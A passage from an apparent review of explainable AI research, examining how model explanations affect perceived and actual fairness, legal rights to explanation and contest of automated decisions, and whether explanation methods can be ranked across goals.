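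Ratings of fairness can also change when the model's advice stays the same. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) had 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. The researchers built two models that made the same recommendation for every biography. One relied on words about work, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "wife" and "engineering". One group of participants saw the work-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw only the recommendations.

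People who saw the work-related words rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for people who saw the gendered words. Both kinds of highlighting came from simple models, which the researchers chose so that the explanations would be faithful. The lower rating is reasonable if fairness depends on how a model reaches its decisions, but it isn't evidence of larger gaps between groups, because the recommendations were identical. A company could therefore make its model seem fairer by choosing which explanation to show.

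The participants in these experiments judged how a model treated other people. People judging decisions about themselves have another reason to be unreliable. Deck and colleagues describe a study in which ratings of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable, and people tended to call unfavourable outcomes unfair whatever explanation they got. In another study, explanations raised perceived fairness even though the researchers had presented the model as unfair. Deck and colleagues suggest that researchers should usually aim for ratings that are high only when the model is fair, rather than as high as possible.

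### Noticing bias and deciding fairly

In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, whichever model they were using, and this lowered women's approval rate relative to men's. When the model used gender, the chart made people more aware of the bias but also made their decisions less fair. The researchers suggest that the chart may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions, which would be a form of over-reliance.

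The chart also made people's decisions more accurate, but the researchers had designed their synthetic data so that women repaid less often than men, so anyone who used gender as a clue would tend to score better. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions.

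With the biographies, the effect on decisions depended on which words the explanation highlighted:

| | No highlighting | Work-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating out of 5 | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors taken for teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in teachers taken for professors | 19.0 points | wider | narrower |

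Without highlighted words, people mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of male professors. Highlighting gendered words roughly halved this gap, although people liked that model less. Highlighting work-related words made the model seem fairer but led to decisions with wider gaps. A researcher who asked only about perceived fairness would therefore have recommended the wrong explanation for reducing these gaps.

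Seeing gendered words in the explanations didn't help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. It did make people more suspicious of the model, and they rejected more of its advice. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, puts the increase at 4.5 percentage points. People became more likely to overrule the model when it said that a woman was a teacher, whether or not she was one. The gap between the error rates for women and men shrank because people mistook fewer women professors for teachers, but also because they mistook more men professors for teachers.

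The choice of biographies made this result likely. The model was wrong about six of the 14, always in line with stereotypes. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have mistaken three of the four women professors for teachers but none of the three men professors, a gap of 75 percentage points. Almost any additional disagreement with the model would therefore narrow the gap. Someone who ignored the biographies and tossed a coin would, on average, have shown no gap and been right half the time.

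Anyone who thinks men and women should bear an equal share of the mistakes can reasonably call the narrower gap an improvement. But a narrower gap doesn't show that the explanation helped people find the mistakes, which is usually why organisations put a person in charge of a model's decisions. A fairness experiment therefore needs to report accuracy and each group's error rates along with the gap.

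### Telling people about the bias directly

If people don't recognise discrimination in a list of inputs, someone could simply tell them about it. Goyal and colleagues tried this after the first ten applicants. They told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, which breaks the 80% rule. They also told some of the people whose model used the university how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants:

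| What people received | Model that used gender | Model that used the university |
|---|---|---|
| Told of the bias, no chart | No significant change | No significant change |
| Told of the bias and the colleges' link to gender, no chart | Not tested | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions were no fairer |
| Told, with the chart | More women approved, but no significant change in the ratio | More people noticed unfairness, and decisions became fairer |

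The researchers think people without the chart still didn't know which predictions to overturn. People with the chart could see where the university had counted against an applicant, and they knew from the extra information why this mattered. The best result for explanations in these experiments came from combining an explanation with facts about the model's overall behaviour that the explanation didn't contain.

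The study compares people's first and second rounds, and everyone heard something about bias before finishing the second. Some of the change could have come from practice, or from answering questions about fairness between rounds. Practice alone probably had little effect, because people who heard about the bias but had no chart didn't change significantly.

Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest giving decision-makers information about a model's fairness. Daish, Dix and colleagues designed a chart for this purpose in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). A vertical line marks how strongly the model favours one ethnic group, and horizontal bars show how much each input contributes to that bias.

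To make such a chart for a real model, they propose starting with a group gap. Let S be the share of the model's parole denials that are correct for the majority group, minus the same share for the minority. The next step is to shuffle the values of one input among the candidates, which breaks its link with everything else, and to calculate S again. After repeating this several times,

contribution of an input = S − average value of S after shuffling that input

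If S is 0.20 and shuffling the number of previous crimes lowers its average to 0.05, that input contributes 0.15. Unlike a LIME explanation, this chart shows how much each input contributes to the difference between groups, so it can pick out an input that is only a proxy for ethnicity.

Daish and colleagues tested the chart with 48 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates based on the Broward County records. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both advice and a bias chart, and the order varied between participants. The researchers copied each criminal history across all combinations of race and sex, so a Black candidate was no more likely to have a serious record or to have reoffended than a white one. This is a good design because it gave participants no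 statistical reason to treat the groups differently.

The researchers created the advice and the charts without a real model. They made the advice right exactly half the time in every group and produced the charts with a random-number generator. Half of the charts showed a large bias and half a small one, regardless of whether the advice was right. An ideal reasoner would therefore have ignored both the advice and the charts.

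The researchers nevertheless report that the chart made decisions fairer. They calculated the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for men and for women, then averaged these differences over all participants. They did the same for race. When people decided alone, the average gap in accuracy was 24 points between the sexes and 27 between the races. Both gaps fell to 17 with advice, and to 11 with advice and a chart. Seven of the ten gaps they tested differed significantly between the three conditions. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout.

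### How much of the improvement was chance

Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and a chart. Daish and colleagues treat any nonzero gap as biased behaviour, but with so few decisions, even an unbiased person will usually have one.

Suppose someone judges four men and four women, with the same 60% chance of being right about each candidate. They might be right about three of the men and two of the women, which is a 25-point gap in accuracy by luck alone. An unbiased person like this would show some gap 72% of the time. Because the researchers ignored the sign of each gap, one person's lucky gap in favour of men doesn't cancel out another's in favour of women.

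It's possible to work out how large the average gap should be if nobody is biased, although the paper doesn't include this calculation. Let *n* be the number of decisions about each group, and let X and Y be the numbers of correct decisions about men and women. Both follow the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in *n* independent attempts with the same chance of success, here 0.6. Then

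average gap from chance alone = E|X − Y| ÷ *n*

which is roughly √(4 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ (π*n*)). The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions should roughly halve it. The table compares the exact values with the reported gaps, in percentage points:

| | Decisions | Gap from chance alone | Reported gap by sex | Reported gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
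| Alone | 8 | 27 | 24 | 27 |
| With advice | 16 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 14 | 11 | 11 |

Chance alone can explain the fall. The reported gaps are mostly a little smaller than the calculated ones, perhaps because the calculation treats every candidate as equally hard to judge. In the experiment, each group contained the same proportion of people who had reoffended, which tends to make the two accuracy scores more alike.

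The gaps in how often people chose to deny parole follow the same pattern. They fell from between 23 and 27 points to 19, and then to between 12 and 14. Chance alone would produce gaps of up to 27, 20 and 14 points, respectively.

Two other results fit this account. The chart showed only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women fell about as much as the gap between races. The gaps also fell when people received advice that was no better than a coin toss, without a chart. Daish and colleagues write that it remains unclear why charts containing no useful information made people fairer, but if the fall is due to the number of decisions, the charts need not have had any effect.

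The researchers report that they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment and found that the different numbers of questions did not cause significant variability. They give no figures from this simulation, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. The chart may still have had some effect, but the published averages can't show one.

They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. The 45% figure is odd for people who were right 60% of the time overall. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so even random denials would be right about half the time.

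A sound version of the experiment would have each person make the same number of decisions in every condition. The researchers could also reanalyse their existing data by repeatedly drawing eight decisions from each condition, with the same mix of candidates, and comparing the gaps in these samples. A better analysis would use every decision to estimate how much a candidate's race or sex affects the chance of parole, and whether that effect is smaller with the chart. It could allow bias to vary in size and direction between participants, so that opposite biases wouldn't cancel out and the researchers wouldn't need to take absolute values.

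The new experiment would also need a real model with a known bias, so that people could learn something from the chart about when to distrust the advice. Some participants should see an equally elaborate but irrelevant chart, like the fake explanations in the second fraud study. Participants in the original experiment found the system harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100 compared with 73 for advice alone, so a bank or parole board would want good evidence of a benefit before adding the chart.

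### Explanations that work better for some groups

Explanations can also cause unfairness, because the errors that Rudin objected to in post-hoc explanations may affect some groups more than others.

Suppose a bank explains a complex model with a short list of rules. Out of 1,000 applicants, 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. The rules give the same answer as the model for 855 of the majority and 75 of the minority. Overall they agree with it 93% of the time, but the rate is 95% for the majority and only 75% for the minority. One minority applicant in four would get an explanation that doesn't match the bank's decision. This can easily happen when the bank chooses the rules that agree with the model most often overall, because the majority makes up most of the applicants.

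Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, argue that differences in explanation quality between groups are a form of unfairness in their own right. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. The usual measures of fairness between groups wouldn't reveal this problem, because a bank could have equal approval and error rates across groups and still give one group worse explanations.

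Counterfactual explanations can be unequal even when they are all accurate. If women who are refused a loan typically need another $8,000 in savings to get one and refused men need $3,000, the advice is much less useful to the women. Deck and colleagues point out that conventional fairness measures don't capture this either, since they are based on who was refused and not on how far each person was from approval.

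Popoola and Sheppard propose a general standard for fair explanations. Let E be the explanation, *x* the details that are relevant to the decision, and *a* and *b* two groups. The standard is

P(E | *x*, A = *a*) = P(E | *x*, A = *b*)

People with the same relevant details should tend to get the same explanations, whatever their group. In the paper's example, two applicants differ only in their group and both get a loan. But in the explanations, one applicant's debt counts more heavily against them, and the other's income counts more in their favor.

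Such a difference could mean that the model weighs debt differently for the two groups. It could also come from the explanation method. LIME, for instance, is partly random and can give different results for the same applicant. Running the method several times on each person would help distinguish these two causes. The standard also requires someone to decide which details are relevant. If the bank counts attendance at a women's college as relevant, a model could penalise it and still pass. A bank that gave everyone the same useless explanation would also pass.

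Researchers who measure these gaps face the same small-sample problem as Daish and colleagues. With only 100 minority applicants, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, and the margin would be much larger for a smaller subgroup, such as older minority women. An audit that compares many small subgroups will find some large gaps by chance.

Explanations that score equally well for every group may still be more useful to some groups than others, because people differ in how well they know financial terms and how much they can change their circumstances. Popoola and Sheppard consider the ability to understand and act on an explanation a separate requirement of fairness, and say that no existing metric measures it. A bank could begin to measure it by comparing the share of refused applicants in each group who can correctly say what would change the decision.

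## Accountability: whether explanations help people challenge decisions

An applicant refused by a bank may know exactly what would change the decision and still be unable to get a mistake in it corrected. She usually needs a body such as a court or a regulator that will hear her complaint and can make the bank act.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines an *actor* as accountable to a *forum* if the actor must explain and defend what it has done, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public officials, who answer to parliaments, courts and auditors, but the definition also fits a bank that has to answer to a regulator for refusing a loan.

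Bovens argues that holding someone to account differs from merely receiving information because the person may face consequences. These can be informal, and an ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still get a mistake corrected. Bovens also says that transparency is not the same as accountability. For example, a bank could publish every detail of its model without anyone having the job of examining it.

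### What could be measured

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail. People may not know the reason for the decision, may lack evidence to test that reason, or may have nowhere to take their evidence. The appeal body may have no clear standards, or people may win their appeal and see nothing change. An explanation solves only the first of these problems.

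Each part of Bovens' definition suggests something that researchers could measure:

| Part of the definition | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| The actor explains its conduct | Share of people who receive the real reasons |
| The forum asks questions | Time and cost of getting an answer |
| The forum passes judgement | Share of wrong decisions overturned, and of right decisions upheld |
| The actor may face consequences | Errors corrected, including other people's, and whether someone takes responsibility |

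Most experiments on explanations measure whether people can predict a model's output or whether they like the explanation, rather than whether they can challenge a decision. Stewart draws the same contrast, between explanations that succeed if the recipient understands and procedures that succeed if the recipient can challenge the decision. Understanding a decision may help someone challenge it, but it doesn't show who was responsible for a mistake. If a bank buys its credit scores from another company, a list of influential inputs won't show whether the bank or the other company got the facts wrong.

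Counting successful appeals can also mislead. Among people who received a wrong decision,

share corrected = share who challenge × share of those challenges that succeed

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people and gives them no reasons. 20 of them appeal, and 15 win. The bank then starts giving reasons, and of the next 100 people it wrongly refuses, 50 appeal and 30 win. The success rate falls from 75% to 60%, but the bank corrects twice as many mistakes. Someone who studied only the appeals could conclude that the reasons had made things worse.

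A good explanation may also prevent appeals by showing some applicants that the bank was right, which saves everyone time. But a convincing false explanation would stop people with good cases from appealing, so a fall in appeals may be a good sign or a bad one.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only in certain cases, such as when the person has consented or a contract makes them necessary. In those two cases, the company must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people the right to see their data and receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

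In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, specified what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not given her an adequate explanation. The agency sent nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

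The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, whose main purpose is to let them state their view and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a form the person can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

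The ruling combines the two standards that divide researchers. An explanation must be useful for challenging the decision and must accurately describe the procedure the company used. The Court was less demanding about how the person can check that accuracy. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to give CK its formula, the values it had assigned to her and a year of other people's scores. Under the ruling, a company that objects to revealing trade secrets or other people's data must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

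CK's case also shows how long a challenge can take. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour. The case then went back to Vienna, because the Court does not decide the dispute itself (*Automated credit assessment*, the Court's 2025 press release on the ruling).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people harmed by an organisation's decision based on certain *high-risk* AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a person made with a system's help.

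It is less clear when the right begins. The AI Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems (Council of the EU, 2026). For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, the new date is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so companies could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

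In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to send the applicant an *adverse-action notice* giving the main reasons. Stewart calls this one of the most developed explanation duties in the world, but notes that it gives applicants no way to verify the reasons. Someone who reads that her debts are too high for her income can't tell from the notice whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or whether removing a disputed debt would have changed the decision. US law separately lets people dispute errors in their credit records, and they do so about 8 million times a year.

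### Which challenges a counterfactual supports

The Court of Justice suggested that companies could tell people how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two uses for this information. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a better one next time. A person contesting a decision wants the organisation to revoke or review it, and needs evidence of a serious possibility of error.

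Recourse and discrimination complaints require different counterfactuals. For recourse, a rejected job applicant needs to know what changes she can make, such as getting another internship. For a discrimination complaint, she needs to know whether she would have got an interview if she had been white, or a man, or younger. Methods designed to produce practical advice leave out characteristics that people can't change, so they may leave out the best evidence of discrimination.

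Even a relevant counterfactual may be only part of the evidence a person needs to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It would help his case to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his condition had lowered his score and that it was irrelevant to the work. He could use reports from previous jobs to do this, but another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

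A person may also argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would be low if he weren't vegan. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual explanation gives him good grounds to object, but he has to know enough about diet, iron and his illness to recognise them.

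Counterfactuals are a poor way of finding simple errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She would discover the mistake if the bank told her it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below some figure, and she knew hers was already lower. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her instead that a larger deposit would have changed the result. Showing her the file and asking whether it is correct would be easier and more reliable.

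### When the decider chooses the explanation

The bank in Aisha's case might choose the unhelpful counterfactual by accident, but a bank that feared a discrimination claim would have a reason to choose it deliberately. Huang and Grote use Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term *explanation hacking* for this practice, in which an organisation selects from many true explanations the ones that suit its interests.

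Post-hoc methods let a bank choose among different explanations of the same decision. LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same loan, and their results depend on settings such as the comparison group. Unlike an engineer trying to repair a model, a bank defending itself has a reason to prefer a flattering explanation, and the applicant usually sees only the one the bank picked. Researchers have also shown that a model can discriminate while common explanation methods produce harmless-looking reasons for its decisions, so a refused applicant can't treat the absence of race or gender from the bank's explanation as evidence that neither played a part.

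One suggested remedy is to require organisations to give the explanation that best conveys why they made a decision. Huang and Grote think this wouldn't protect everyone. An employer might reject an applicant mainly for reasons other than race, but might still have accepted an otherwise identical applicant of another race. Huang and Grote think the applicant should be able to challenge the decision on that basis, even if the employer's model shows no large gap between groups.

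They would instead let people query the model themselves. Stewart proposes a detailed version called *counterfactual interrogation*. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the model, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. In Stewart's example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This wouldn't prove unlawful discrimination, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

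The number of tests matters because characteristics can affect a decision in combination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man with the same qualifications, but accept a white man. Changing only the black woman's race or only her gender would not reveal this, because she would still be rejected. With three characteristics and one alternative for each, there are seven combinations to try. With six there are 63, more than Stewart's limit allows. But if questions were unlimited, people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or learn private information.

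People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers, an idea they take from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. This would cost much more than generating a counterfactual automatically, and Huang and Grote do not settle how much cost is reasonable.

Some officials worry about the number of challenges. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on regulating and designing AI, using a French system for detecting welfare fraud as an example. One predicted that institutions which handled explanations and challenges properly would be "submerged by requests". Stewart expects far fewer requests, because a population of about 200 million Americans files only 8 million credit disputes a year. That estimate may be too low, since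 an easier and more useful procedure could attract more people.

A company could also make its system behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests and recommends unannounced inspections by regulators. Letting applicants choose the questions reduces the company's control, but someone still has to check that the answers come from the real system.

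### Evidence from 168 legal cases

Stewart also looked for evidence that being able to test a decision matters more than receiving a good explanation. The study covers 168 challenges to automated decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas including employment, housing, credit, policing and welfare. Stewart found them in legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and academic surveys. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

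People had *full access* to evidence if they obtained the system's inputs and outputs, along with either its logic or enough comparable cases. They had *partial access* if they could see outputs or infer patterns from them. Stewart separately rated the explanations that organisations had given. Among the cases that had ended, the results were:

| Quality of explanation | Successful with access to evidence | Successful without access |
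|---|---|---|
| High | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 (92%) | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 (94%) | 0 of 4 |

With access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whatever the explanation was like. All four people or groups who had a good explanation but no access lost.

In 2023, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup. The agency could compare many applicants' results, which showed that the company's hiring software filtered out older people. In 2016, by contrast, Eric Loomis lost a challenge in Wisconsin to the use of the COMPAS risk model in his sentencing. According to Stewart, Loomis couldn't contest his score because he couldn't find out how the model had weighted the facts about him.

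The table can't show that access caused the successes, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers often turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. People who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. Government agencies had access in all their completed cases, but they also have expert lawyers and can choose which cases to bring.

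The study provides even less evidence about the value of explanations. People with access won so often that a good explanation could hardly have improved their chances. The numbers for people without access are tiny. Even if a good explanation gave them an even chance of winning, four of them would all lose about one time in 16. Explanations may matter most before a case begins, by helping people realise that something is wrong, and a study of existing cases can't detect that effect.

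Stewart's categories for explanation and access also overlap. The appendix gives a credit refusal with listed factors as an example of a high-quality explanation, and the factors in US adverse-action notices as an example of partial access to evidence. Some people may therefore count as having had access because of the explanation they received, which weakens the claim that access matters and explanations don't.

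Stewart classified every case alone. Rating 50 of them again two weeks later, Stewart gave the same answer 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the question, but this doesn't show that someone else would have agreed. The paper also describes three lost cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as ones in which people had evidence, while its appendix lists all three as having none. The main results report success in 101 of 109 completed cases with access and 1 of 11 without. Counting the cases in the appendix gives 94 of 101 and 1 of 14. The large overall difference remains, but a result based on four cases could easily change.

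Success in this study also doesn't always mean that someone got a wrong decision reversed. The appendix lists CK's case as a success with full access, although the Court of Justice only interpreted the law and sent the case back. Six challenges to online platforms failed even though Stewart rates them as having full access. Stewart attributes these losses mainly to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many claims about what their users post, and evidence can't help much when the law doesn't recognise the complaint.

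A controlled experiment could measure what explanations add. Researchers could create loan files, plant errors in some of them, and ask volunteers to appeal on the applicants' behalf. Each volunteer would be randomly assigned to receive a bare refusal, the bank's reasons, the full file, or the file and a chance to test the model. Experienced adjudicators who didn't know where the errors were would then decide the appeals. The researchers could count how many errors each group got corrected, how many correct decisions it got overturned, and how long the process took. They could also see whether receiving reasons made people more likely to appeal, which legal records can't show.

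### Reasons owed whatever the outcome

Some philosophers think people may be owed reasons even if such an experiment found no benefit. Vredenburgh published an influential defence of a right to explanation in 2022. Huang and Grote describe this right as based on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after their own interests with some knowledge of how others make decisions about them. Contesting past decisions and planning for future ones are both central to this.

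Suppose a bank correctly refuses 1,000 people and tells only half of them why. Nobody has grounds for a successful appeal, so appeals correct no errors in either half. But the people who know the reasons can check them, decide whether to object, and make plans. If Vredenburgh is right, the bank has treated the people it didn't tell worse, even though it refused them correctly.

An explanation that nobody can understand or use doesn't serve the interest that is supposed to justify the right to an explanation, so whether people can understand and use explanations still needs to be tested. Huang and Grote cite critics who say that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. Other critics object to demanding more openness about algorithms than about human decisions. Some would prefer independent institutions to establish that models are safe,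 much as they do for medicines.

Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives give individuals no role. An institution might certify that the hospital's model is right about 95% of patients, but Yaojun would still need a way to argue that he is one of the other 5%. The Court of Justice justified the right to an explanation on similar grounds, holding that people can't properly use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

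Krishnan argued that the cause of an output is not its justification, so the reasons that explanation methods produce may also differ from the ones people are owed. One expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed likewise said that describing a system doesn't establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". A loan applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score still needs someone at the bank to explain why the bank considers postcodes a fair basis for lending.

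Counting overturned decisions also misses mistakes that were prevented. Bovens notes that accountability works partly through prevention and anticipation. A bank that expects to defend its reasons may remove an input it couldn't justify, so fewer people have grounds to appeal. Researchers might detect this by comparing error rates before and after a duty to explain takes effect.

The hardest case for outcome measures is a correct decision with a false explanation. Suppose a bank rightly refuses a woman a loan because of missed payments but tells her that her salary is too low. An appeal would fail, and she may never discover the real reason. She might waste a year looking for better-paid work, which a long enough study could record as a harm. But even if she ignores the letter, the bank has failed to tell her truthfully why it refused her, and outcome measures would miss that failure.

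For someone who believes that people are owed the real reasons for a decision, faithfulness is part of the goal and not only a proxy for later benefits. How much weight to give it against quicker or more accurate decisions is a moral choice, like the choice of a utility function. Regulators could measure faithfulness directly by sampling refusal letters, changing the inputs that each letter cites as reasons, and checking whether the model's decision changes as the letter implies.

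## Whether methods can be ranked across different goals

A bank that tested its explanation tools for safety, fairness and accountability might well find that a different tool did best on each test. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed organising such results in a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. For example, one cell might hold the result for doctors who used a decision tree less than four levels deep to identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

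### How the table would work

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to use the table to predict results that nobody had measured, much as an online shop predicts what a customer will like from other customers' ratings. They suggested *matrix factorisation*, which describes every task and every method with a few numbers, called factors. A computer chooses the numbers so that this formula comes close to the known cells:

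predicted score = (task's factor 1 × method's factor 1) + (task's factor 2 × method's factor 2) + …

Suppose two factors fit the data well and seem to represent speed and detail. Bedside diagnosis has a weight of 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for detail, and an audit for discrimination has the reverse. A short rule list has values of 8 for speed and 2 for detail, so its predicted score is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 for diagnosis and 2.6 for the audit. The developer of a new method could test it on a few tasks, estimate its values for speed and detail, and predict its scores on the other tasks.

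The computed factors are only numbers, so people have to guess what each one means and then test the guess. For tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that the factors might include whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time they have, and how expert they are. For methods, they suggested how many pieces of information an explanation contains and whether those pieces are raw inputs, familiar concepts or whole examples. They proposed testing these guesses on simplified tasks to save money, though Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals is a reason to be careful with such tasks.

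### A nearly empty table

Filling the table would take a lot of work, because each cell needs a test in a real application. In the second fraud study, 500 payments at 67 seconds each took more than nine hours of expert work and filled one cell. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of problems, such as loan cases in which a model's output must help a lawyer decide whether a lender discriminated. Each collection would also need experts who had agreed to do the work.

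Published research fills very little of the table. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The search would have missed studies that described their participants in other words, so the true share may be higher. But many studies with people use simplified tasks, and their results don't belong in the table.

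Chen and colleagues drew a similar map in 2021, with eight groups of methods at the top and uses such as debugging at the bottom. They put a cloud in the middle because researchers had established so few links between methods and uses.

Colin and colleagues filled a small table of their own, at a cost of about $50 a cell. It covers their three tests of how well people could predict an image model's answers. Each score is the accuracy of people who had studied heat maps divided by the accuracy of people who hadn't, so 1 means no benefit:

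| Method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, and it was the only one that helped significantly with both the wolves and the leaves. But Grad-CAM has the highest average score over the three tests, because of its large lead with the wolves. If we average the methods' ranks instead, Saliency comes first because of its result in the fox test, where no method made a significant difference. So three reasonable ways of combining the same 18 numbers each put a different method first, even though similar people did the same kind of task in every test.

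### Why the cells are hard to compare

Tests of different goals also produce results in different units. An audit counts the faults people find, a fairness experiment measures a gap in percentage points, and a study of appeals might report the share of wrong decisions that people overturned. Researchers can convert these results to a common scale, but the conversion can distort the comparison. In the leaf test, people who saw no heat maps were right about 75% of the time, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33 on Colin and colleagues' scale, slightly less than Grad-CAM scored in the wolf test.

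The scores also depend on the users and on the baseline. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful explanation for a novice may not be the best one for an expert. The experiment on meals showed that explained advice looks much better when compared with no advice than when compared with the AI's answers alone. If some researchers used the first baseline and others the second, a ranking of their results would mostly reflect which baseline each had chosen.

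Some methods don't suit some tasks at all. Orgad and colleagues list what different audiences need: developers may want an analysis of individual training examples, clinicians want explanations in terms of medical features, and policymakers want a summary of the whole system. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary wouldn't tell a refused applicant how to get a loan, so its score on that task would be missing however much funding researchers had. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers voting rules that can rank AI systems when some scores are missing. But a score could be missing because the method doesn't suit the task, because nobody has run the test, or because someone got a disappointing result and didn't publish it. A ranking that treats these cases alike could be badly wrong.

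### Goals that pull apart

Even with a full table in common units, a feature that helps with one goal may not help with another. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, looked for such differences in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). They asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate the importance of 12 properties of explanations for each of six uses. The experts ranked completeness, meaning that an explanation covers everything the AI takes into account, third for auditing a model, with an average of 4.37 out of 5, but last for supporting a decision, with 3.11. A group of 32 people who owned investments also ranked it third for auditing, and tenth for decisions.

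These ratings are opinions about what would help, not measured effects. Both groups also rated brevity low for both uses, so when making decisions they wanted other things, such as knowing how certain the AI was, rather than short explanations.

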